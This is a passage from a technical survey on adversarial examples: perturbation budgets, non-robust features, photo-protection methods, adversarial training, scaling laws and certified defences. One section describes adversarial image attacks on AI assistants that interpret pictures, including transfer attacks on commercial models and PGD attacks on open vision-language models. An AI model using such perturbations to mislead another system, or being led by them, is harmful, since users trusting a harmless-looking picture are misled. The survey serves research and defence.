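One reply to the critics is that a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. The ordinary ResNet-50 that PGD fooled on every test image at 4/255 therefore also has zero robust accuracy on those images at 8/255 and 16/255. The same reasoning applies to some attackers without a norm limit. Someone who uploads an image file and only needs to preserve its content can crop it, add a border or add faint noise, so this attacker can fool any model that faint noise can fool.

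The argument applies only to attackers who can make the small change. A man in a wig cannot control individual pixel values, so a face recogniser's weakness to noise of 4/255 does not show that a disguise will fool it. The attacker also has to find the perturbation, which is much harder without the model's weights, as the low transfer rates at 4/255 showed.

A defence against small changes can still fail against larger, visible ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST defence by Mądry and colleagues, which was then the best available for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They left each digit and a two-pixel margin around it untouched, and let the attacker change the rest of the background. Robust accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read every digit. A second attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and repeated this until the model made an error. It needed no gradients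 and a median of six queries.

To withstand an attacker who can edit pixels freely, a classifier must at least be robust at a small ε. A low robustness score at that ε is therefore a useful warning, but a high score is only weak evidence that the classifier will withstand visible edits.

### When a person also sees the image

Low visibility helps an attacker when a person sees the image and might act on a suspicion. If the two chances are independent, the attack's overall chance of success is:

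chance of fooling the model × chance that the person does not object

With the figures for M-Attack-V2 from the previous section, this comes to 32% on GPT-6 Astra at 8/255 and 39% at 16/255. On Grok 4.7 it is 71% at 8/255 and 58% at 16/255. The fainter attack is therefore better against Grok 4.7 but not against GPT-6 Astra. The participants in that study were looking for altered images, so ordinary users would probably object less often, which would favour the larger budget.

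The value of an imperceptible change also depends on what a human reviewer is checking for. Gilmer and colleagues proposed several attacks in which someone tries to get a pirated video, a compromising photograph or other banned content past an automated upload filter. People already evade such filters with obvious edits. Pirates crop a sports broadcast or film it from a television screen, and viewers put up with the result because they want to see the match. Hiding adversarial noise gains the attacker little, because a human moderator would reject the banned content with or without visible noise. The need for invisible changes in this setting is still hypothetical.

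Phishing pages have to fool both a detector and a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector's stricter threshold. They did not tell participants that the study was about phishing, because people who expect it are harder to deceive. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others as phishing. These results are good evidence that appearance matters to real attackers. But victims do not see the genuine page next to the fake one, so the fake can look plausible without being a nearly exact copy.

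Medical images are a more speculative case. A dishonest clinic might add faint noise to a healthy scan so that software reports a disease and an insurer pays for treatment. A doctor who read the scan would still see no disease, so the fraud would work only if the doctor trusted the software or checked the scan only for signs of tampering. The real-world evasion cases that NIST describes involve face recognition, phishing and malware, not medicine.

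Attackers have more reason to use invisible changes against AI assistants that interpret pictures. A user might give the assistant a photograph from a website and ask what it shows. The picture looks innocent to the user, and the harm arises because the assistant misidentifies it. M-Attack-V2 demonstrated this kind of error on commercial models, though only in experiments.

Some assistants are also exposed to white-box attacks because anyone can download their weights. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested two of them, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, by applying untargeted PGD to the images in a set of questions about pictures and measuring how far accuracy fell. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger perturbation budgets. This may be partly because it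 had less accuracy to lose. Both models are old, so the M-Attack-V2 results are more relevant to the assistants people use now.

### What small changes reveal about a model

Faint perturbations are also useful in research, whether or not attackers use them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) used them to argue that networks rely on real patterns in images that people do not see.

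They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse this relationship within the budget:

average of [the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] < 0

Suppose a classifier can use two measurements to tell cats from dogs. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If both are normally distributed, the sign of the first gives the right answer 84% of the time and the sign of the second 99.4% of the time, so ordinary training will favour the second. But an attacker who can change each measurement by 0.1 cuts the accuracy of the second to 0.6%, while reducing that of the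 first only to 82%.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with labels that look wrong to people:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a target class, such as "cat".
2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network label the image "cat".
3. They stored the altered image with the label "cat", although people would still see a dog.
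4. They trained a new network only on such images and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

In one version they chose each target at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, became a "cat". They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on unaltered Restricted ImageNet images |
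|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because it pairs each class's visible features with the wrong label. A network that had learned only what people see would call nearly every dog in the test set a "cat". An accuracy of 43.7% means the network learned something about real cats from faint patterns on pictures of other things.

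The experiment depends on the small budget. If the perturbation had visibly turned the dogs into cats, the result would have been unremarkable.

Ilyas and colleagues also used the second kind of training set to study transfer. They made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, labelled them by the fixed rule and trained five other network designs on them. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This supports the idea that attacks transfer because models learn similar non-robust features, though five designs are a small sample.

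### Replies and rival explanations

Gabriel Goh replied that the perturbations might contain a slight visible trace of the target class. He found that such traces could explain a small part of the accuracy with random targets, but they cannot explain the result with the fixed rule, where visible features are misleading.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other models and from which a new network cannot learn to classify real images. Some adversarial examples therefore seem to be just faults in one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features cause some adversarial examples.

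*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. If they are as good as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn a good general description of images from them, not just the labels of one task. According to the overview in *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), non-robust features do poorly when a network learns without labels or has to apply what it learned to a new task. They may be shortcuts that suit one way of training. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the related philosophical question of whether such features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. They may have some meaning for people, since Veerabadran and colleagues found that faint perturbations slightly influence human choices.

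Geometry can explain why small changes cause errors without assuming that images contain hidden features. In a space with many dimensions, most points lie close to any region that is not extremely rare. Suppose images followed a normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A typical image would lie about 55 units from the centre. If a classifier made errors on 1% of such images, at least half of all images would lie within 2.33 units of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. With an error rate of one in 100 million, that distance would still be only 5.6 units, about a tenth of the distance to the centre.

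Gilmer and colleagues describe a proof, for an artificial dataset, that a network's error rate limits its ℓ2 robustness. Networks trained on that dataset came close to the limit. The researchers add that nobody had shown such a tight limit for real images, which are spread less evenly through the input space.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues counts against geometry as a full explanation. They changed the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network used, then trained a new network in the ordinary way. It was much more robust than one trained on the original images, although the number of dimensions and the training method were the same. The linear explanation, in which many small effects add up, also does not show why one set of images should produce a more robust network than another.

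These accounts are partly compatible. Geometry can explain why a correctly classified image usually has a misclassified one nearby, and non-robust features can explain why the same perturbation often works on several models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and can interfere with one another.

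### Protecting one's own photographs

Some people want to add adversarial perturbations to their own photographs before posting them online, for example to stop software from putting their faces into fake videos. They want the photographs to look good and can compare them with the originals, so low visibility matters more to them than to most criminals. These perturbations target generators rather than classifiers, but the methods are much the same.

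*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents AIR, a method for protecting photographs from face-swapping software. Such software first extracts a list of numbers that represents the person's identity. AIR changes the photograph so that eight public face-recognition networks extract a different identity, in the hope that the face-swapping software will do the same. It combines noise of up to 0.02, or about 5/255, with a change in the apparent lighting.

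Lyu and colleagues tested AIR on five face-swapping models that it had not used. They compared each swapped face with 1,000 photographs and counted how often the right person was not the closest match. They also used Amazon's face-recognition service, which scores similarity from 0 to 100. These are the results for four of the models:

| Face-swapping model | Right person not the closest match: ordinary photo | Protected photo | Amazon similarity: ordinary photo | Protected photo |
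|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSwap | 0.7% | 69.9% | 69.3 | 14.9 |
| MegaGAN | 1.6% | 79.6% | 69.7 | 13.7 |
| FaceShifter | 0.9% | 81.1% | 70.6 | 11.3 |
| DiffSwap | 44.8% | 97.0% | 40.5 | 7.4 |

DiffSwap had the highest figure, 97.0%, but it failed to preserve the person's identity in 44.8% of cases even without protection. Protection made a larger difference for the other three models.

Changing the lighting reduced the amount of noise the attack needed. On MegaGAN, noise alone had a success rate of 44.4% at a budget of 0.02 and 62.8% at 0.05. The lighting change alone reached 53.6%, and combining it with noise at the 0.02 budget reached 79.6%.

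The changes to the protected photographs were sometimes noticeable, however. Seventy-two people rated how noticeable the artefacts in each picture were, on a scale of 1 to 5. For AIR's pictures, 34.5% of ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 7.4% for the originals. Two older protections did worse, at 61.1% and 74.1%, but they used a noise budget of 0.05. Lyu and colleagues conclude that AIR works without noticeable noise, which is hard to reconcile with a third of its ratings being 4 or 5.

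Blocking image personalisation is a different problem. In personalisation, someone trains an image generator on a few photographs of a person to create new pictures of them. The protection alters the photographs before the generator trains on them, so it is strictly a form of poisoning. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* presents HAAD, a method that repeatedly trains part of the generator on the photograph and then changes the photograph to make it harder to learn from. Volunteers could barely detect its noise at 4/255, as the previous section described.

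The protection is less impressive at that budget. CAAT, an earlier method in the same comparison, lowered the measured similarity between the generated faces and the real person from 0.69 to 0.55, which probably still leaves a recognisable face. AdvDM, another earlier method, raised the similarity to 0.76. An improved version of HAAD did best on 10 of the 12 combinations of measure, dataset and training method. That is an advance, but outperforming these methods is not enough to show that it makes a photograph safe.

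Someone protecting a photograph may also not know what type of software will be used on it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, found that gradients from different types of generator were almost perpendicular, so attacking the average of their losses made little progress. Their method instead pushes the photograph's internal representation in every generator towards that of one chosen target picture. They report strong protection at budgets as low as 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

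These protections may not last long. Lyu and colleagues report that JPEG compression, resizing and rotation had little effect on AIR, Zhang and colleagues report good resistance to compression and scaling, and the paper on HAAD reports resistance to several methods of removing the noise. But in each case the designers tested their own protection against operations they had chosen.

Someone who wants to misuse a photograph also has the advantage of moving second. Gilmer and colleagues observe that this advantage is large, because the second mover can adapt to what the other side has done. The owner has to choose the perturbation before posting the photograph and cannot update copies that other people have already saved. Someone who wants to misuse it can then wait for a better generator, try several ways of cleaning the image or train a model on protected pictures.

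The case for studying imperceptible changes is therefore strongest in research on what networks learn, where the experiment depends on a small budget. In protective uses, people do want changes they can barely see, but the protection has not been shown to last. For security, the best reason to test small budgets is that a system that fails against them will also fail against anyone able to make larger changes of the same kind. Invisibility itself matters most for AI assistants, where the user may see a harmless-looking picture. Attackers of identity checks and banned-content filters have so far managed with cropping, masks and wigs, and a test limited to faint noise would miss most of what they do.

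## Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks a network's training images while the network is learning, and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. It is the most widely studied defence against adversarial examples, and nearly all the robust networks in the earlier sections were trained this way.

### The min–max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as one problem inside another:

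minimise over θ: the average of [the maximum of J(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the average is over the training images. The inner problem is a fixed-budget attack. The outer problem is ordinary training on the attacked images instead of the originals.

In practice, PGD usually approximates the inner maximum. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, set out the general procedure. With common CIFAR-10 settings, one training step goes like this:

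1. Take a batch of images, often 128, with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack every image, starting from random noise and taking ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then discard the attacked images.

By the time the same photograph comes up again in training, the weights have changed and the old perturbation may no longer fool the network, so the program computes a new one.

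In the earlier linear example, the strongest ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Doubling every weight doubles both the score and this reduction, so training cannot counter the attack by scaling up the weights. It has to shift weight towards patterns where the classes differ by more than the attacker can change.

### TRADES

Plain adversarial training computes its loss only on attacked images. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses both versions of each image:

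loss = J(x, y) + β · [the maximum over δ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ(x) · ln[pᵢ(x)/pᵢ(x + δ)], which is zero when the two lists are the same and grows as they differ more. The constant β sets how heavily the loss penalises changes in these probabilities under attack.

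Suppose two networks for a two-class task give the correct class these probabilities:

| | Unaltered image | Attacked image | J | KL | Loss, β = 1 | Loss, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| Network B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.357 | 0.006 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

With β = 1, training favours network A, which does better on unaltered images, but with β = 5 it favours network B, whose output changes less under attack.

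### Why training costs so much

The attack accounts for most of the computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), counts the cost in forward passes. An ordinary training step costs about three: one forward pass, and a backward pass worth about two. An attack step needs no gradients for the weights, so its backward pass is cheaper and the whole step costs about two. Ten attack steps cost 20, one more pass gives the probabilities for the unaltered image, and the TRADES loss adds six. That makes 27, or nine times the cost of ordinary training. The same count gives 2k + 7 for k attack steps:

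| Attack steps | Cost in forward passes | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1× |
| 1 | 9 | 3× |
| 3 | 13 | 4.3× |
| 10 | 27 | 9× |
| 20 | 47 | 15.7× |

Adversarial training with single-step attacks is risky. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet and found that it made networks robust to single-step attacks. However, some of their networks did better on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin et al. called this "label leaking". It happens because the attack uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. A related failure is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks.

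### The CIFAR-10 record

Besides its standard AutoAttack results, RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks when these find a lower robust accuracy. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied plain adversarial training to a small network, ResNet-18, and got 85.04% clean and 44.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, which gives an idea of where the field started. The measured benefit of their own addition to the network depended on the test. It raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack.

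By 2023, larger networks and millions of generated training images had raised the record for robust accuracy to 70.69%, and a change of architecture then raised it to 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. MeanSparse, also from 2024, is the top model on RobustBench, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It uses the same network design as theirs, WideResNet-94-16, and after training it suppresses small deviations of the network's internal signals from their averages. It misclassifies 6.4% of the images without any attack and another 18.3% when they are attacked.

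The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so later results have to come from elsewhere. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces the last layer of the network by Bartoldson and colleagues with one that compares an image's internal representation with a typical representation of each class. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The 76.4% is less certain than the leaderboard figures. The new layer contains a step that misleads gradient attacks, so Wang devised a special test that mostly uses attacks computed on substitute versions of the model. The modified model's prediction for one image also depends partly on the other images in the batch.

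### ImageNet and web-scale training

Progress on ImageNet came first from better networks and training recipes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes made a large difference, especially using a few convolutional layers in place of the layer that cuts an image into patches. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four models adversarially trained at 4/255. A ResNet-101 has 42.2% robust accuracy, and Swin-L, a transformer more than four times as large, has 62.3%. The ResNet also had a shorter training run, so size and design do not explain the whole difference.

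The next large gain came from training on more data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented AdvXL, which trains on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images. It beat the earlier ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points. To limit computation, AdvXL attacks each image for only two or three steps and does most of its training on 84 × 84 images, which have about a seventh as many pixels as the usual 224 × 224. It then finishes training on far fewer images at full size.

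| ImageNet model, 4/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | On RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse with Swin-L (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% | yes, ranked first |
| AdvXL with ViT-g (2024) | 83.9% | 71.0% | no |
| Wu and colleagues (2025) | not given | 71.54% | no |

The last result comes from *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used generated images instead of pictures from the web. The leaderboard's 62% is therefore about nine points behind the best published results.

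AdvXL has a successor for models that connect images with text. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, ΔCLIP, on attacked web images from the start, whereas earlier work had only fine-tuned models that were already trained. They report robustness on ImageNet about 20% higher than the previous best models. ΔCLIP labels pictures by matching them to class names, without training on ImageNet's labels, so the 20% gain is not an improvement on AdvXL's 71.0%.

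### Why more training data helps

Networks overfit to attacked images more than to ordinary ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tracks a ResNet-18 as it trains on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on the test images jumps at epoch 100 (the 100th pass through the training set), when training first switches to smaller weight updates, then falls for the rest of the run as the network overfits. A larger supply of new images delays the overfitting.

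Theoretical results also support this. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model from earlier work, in which an image is its class's average picture plus random noise. In this model, a single labelled example can be enough to classify unaltered images well, but the number needed for a robust classifier grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixel values. When a classifier learns from one example, the noise in that example ends up in its weights. The effects of this noise mostly cancel on an unaltered image, but an attacker can exploit it, and only averaging over more examples removes it.

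CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the record models rely on generated ones. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images, with one real image for every seven generated. Another of their models, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7%, above the earlier record.

More training data improves robustness much less without adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 mostly ordinary models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They attacked the models with visible changes, such as coloured geometric masks, instead of ℓp attacks. The attack success rate was 3.2 points lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower with a model ten times as large. Larger models also tended to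 be trained on more data, so these figures do not cleanly separate the two effects. Data quality seemed to matter too, since models trained on uncurated web images often did worse than their dataset size would suggest.

### Scaling laws and the 90% plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether scale alone could solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained more than 200 networks, varying the number of weights N, the number of training images D and the quality of the generated images, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For perfect generated images it is:

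L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and dataset grow, but the constant 0.48 remains. A second fit gives accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack as 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L, where L is the loss. A loss of 0.48 gives an accuracy of 89.8%, which explains the plateau near 90%.

According to the scaling laws, the previous record model, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it had seen, and model size (N) and the amount of training data (D) should grow at about the same rate. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, then beat it by 71.59% to 70.69%.

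The plateau is less certain. It assumes that generated images match real ones perfectly. With the best generator in the study, the constant rises from 0.48 to about 0.56, which lowers the ceiling to about 84% by the same conversion. A different formula that fitted the data about equally well has a constant of 0.52 for perfect images, which gives a ceiling of about 87%. Both formulas describe one family of networks trained in one way. MeanSparse gained 1.6 points over the 73.71% model without increasing scale, so the ceiling may not hold for other methods.

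Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best model used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates the scaling laws to several hundred million times that amount of computation. It is better read as a sign that scale alone cannot practically reach human accuracy than as a forecast.

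### What people see in the attacked images

The human accuracy in that comparison comes from the labelling test described earlier, in which 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model no longer fitted their labels. That is 7.3% of the 10,000 test images, yet the average human error was 9.5%. The two figures differ because they count different things:

| Attacked test images | Number | Average human errors |
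|---|---|---|
| Model still correct | 7,371 | 0 (assumed) |
| Model fooled, label still fits | 1,902 | about 328 |
| Model fooled, label no longer fits | 727 | about 626 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 954 |

The average accuracy of 90.46% reflects 954 errors. About a third of these were on images whose label still fitted, and people got about 100 of the 727 invalid images "right", partly by luck. Nobody labelled the 7,371 images in the first row, so the count of zero errors there is an assumption. The attack did not cause all the errors, since the same people mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 of the 2,629 images before the attack.

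The scaling plateau and the human figure are both near 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues call them consistent. The match could easily be a coincidence rather than evidence of a shared limit, because the plateau depends heavily on the choice of formula and few people took part in the human study.

The test implies that 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is the wrong goal for the 8/255 budget, because a model that reached it would give the official label to hundreds of pictures that people see as something else. But these pictures account for only a minority of the best model's failures. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate rises from 90.46% to 96.46%, which leaves a gap of about 17 points. The count would probably differ for another model, since AutoAttack fits its changes to the network it attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues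 suggest having people identify the invalid images and removing them from the benchmark.

Robust models also seem to disagree with people for reasons other than noise. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". For each picture, ten of the 60 participants chose between the two labels. The four models used to create the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average has to be 50%, because the two models always chose different labels and each person's choice had to match one of them. The results therefore show only that none of the four models was much closer to people than the others.

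Seventeen other robust models provide a better test, because Reznik and colleagues did not design the pictures to fool them. These models matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other's choices 81.3% of the time.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually give clean and robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, filled this gap for 186 RobustBench models. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

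| Dataset and budget | Models | Against a matched design | Exact matches only | Against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 | −29.5 |

The matched comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, since the best ordinary models often have newer designs and far more data. However, 94 of the matches are approximate. Where Bunzel found no published accuracy for a design, he used the accuracy of a related design, such as WideResNet-40-8 for the larger WideResNet-70-16.

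The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points looks too high. Bunzel puts the top CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its approximate match. That implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is exactly his CIFAR-10 figure for WideResNet-40-8, while his CIFAR-100 figure for a similar network is 80.75%. He seems to have used the wrong dataset's figure for at least this model, so the 14.0 points from exact matches is the safer estimate, though it is based on only ten models.

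The accuracy loss on ImageNet may be larger than the table shows, because the ordinary networks there use an older training recipe and a newer one gives better accuracy. The robust models also differ in their use of extra data, so no column isolates the effect of adversarial training on accuracy.

### Whether the cost is inherent

Bunzel cites a 2019 argument by Tsipras and colleagues that the trade-off is inherent, whatever the training method. The earlier example of two measurements for telling cats from dogs shows how this can happen. The first measurement is noisy but hard to reverse, and the second is precise but easy to reverse. The best ordinary classifier uses both and is right 99.6% of the time, but only 2.3% of the time if an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.1. The best linear classifier under that attack ignores the second measurement and is right 84% of the time without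 an attack and 82% with one. More data would not help, because the attacker could still reverse the precise measurement.

But the conflict depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can shift each measurement by only 0.01, the second measurement alone still gives 97.7% accuracy under attack. The argument proves that the conflict is unavoidable for some tasks at some budgets, but not that it is unavoidable for classifying photographs at a budget of 8/255.

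Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual definition of robustness creates part of the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy, because it requires the same output everywhere within the budget, even where the right answer changes. The invalid images give this argument some support. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks partly like a dog after the weaker attack used in training, and the network still has to learn to call it a horse. Their evidence of such training images was only preliminary, so nobody knows how much these images reduce clean accuracy.

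Wang, Ye and colleagues attribute the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy to the way training treats images close to a class boundary. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the images whose predicted class an attack could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust. Full-strength attacks on images near the boundary therefore seem to complicate the boundary while adding little robustness. Earlier researchers had disagreed about how to treat these images, and some methods give them extra weight. Wang, Ye and colleagues use weaker attacks on them and add a loss term that encourages consistent predictions. They report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than 14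 recent methods.

Recent results also suggest that much of the early loss of clean accuracy was avoidable. The average clean accuracy of RobustBench's ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, and the best robust accuracies also rose. AdvXL has 83.9% clean accuracy, higher than any ImageNet model on the leaderboard, and much higher robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is still 7.1 points below the 91.0% of the best ordinary model in VanillaBench.

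People label clean photographs well and are hard to fool with faint noise, but this does not prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because the attacks used to test them targeted networks. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their human results do not show how people would do against an attack designed to fool people. No model on RobustBench has yet matched the clean accuracy of the best ordinary models, and the few that have beaten an ordinary network of matched design did so by at most 0.4 points.

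## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a better attack may still succeed. A certified defence proves, for a given image, that no perturbation of size up to R changes the model's prediction. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including those that use the model's weights and those not yet invented.

A certificate guarantees that no change to an image within a stated radius will alter the model's prediction, but that prediction may be wrong, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate at that radius. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

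### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one that labels an image by a vote over noisy copies. The usual procedure comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run f on about 100 such copies, and note the most common class.
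2. Run f on a much larger set of new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to that class.
4. If p is above one half, output the class with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64 in ℓ2.

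The proof asks how far an attacker can shift the vote. Adding δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, for which the winning share falls from p to:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a shift of 0.5 can lower the vote from 90% to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 can lower it to 50%. The argument depends only on f's votes, so it works for a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that it is impossible to guarantee a larger radius without knowing more about f or the votes for the other classes.

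The guarantee covers an ℓ2 ball, which is a poor fit for ℓ∞ attacks. On a 224 × 224 image, changing every value by 0.42/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.64. On the smaller images in CIFAR-10, the same length allows a change of about 3/255 to every value. High-resolution images stay recognisable under more noise, so the defender can partly compensate by using a larger σ.

More noise also destroys information. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%. They trained f on noisy images so that it could recognise them. A later alternative, described in *Beyond Classification* (2025), uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy, then gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still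 holds, because the diffusion model and classifier together count as f. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports better certificates from adapting the classifier to the slightly unnatural images the diffusion model produces.

Sampling takes most of the computing time. Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p equals 1, so the number of copies limits the radius it can certify. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is 1.5σ with 100 copies, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 for CIFAR-10. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through the network,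 and reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones. Within the certified radius, an attacker cannot change the winner of the ideal vote but can push its majority close to 50%, so that a system estimating the vote from few samples abstains, which is still a failure if the system has to give an answer.

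### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) follows a range of images through the network at once. For an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel value x becomes an interval from x − ε to x + ε. For example, if a neuron has weights of 2 and −1 on inputs of 0.5 ± 0.1 and 0.3 ± 0.1, the centre of its output is 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the half-width is (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.4 and 1.0. IBP then applies the usual non-linear function, ReLU, to both ends of the interval, which replaces any negative number with zero. The image is certified if the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score.

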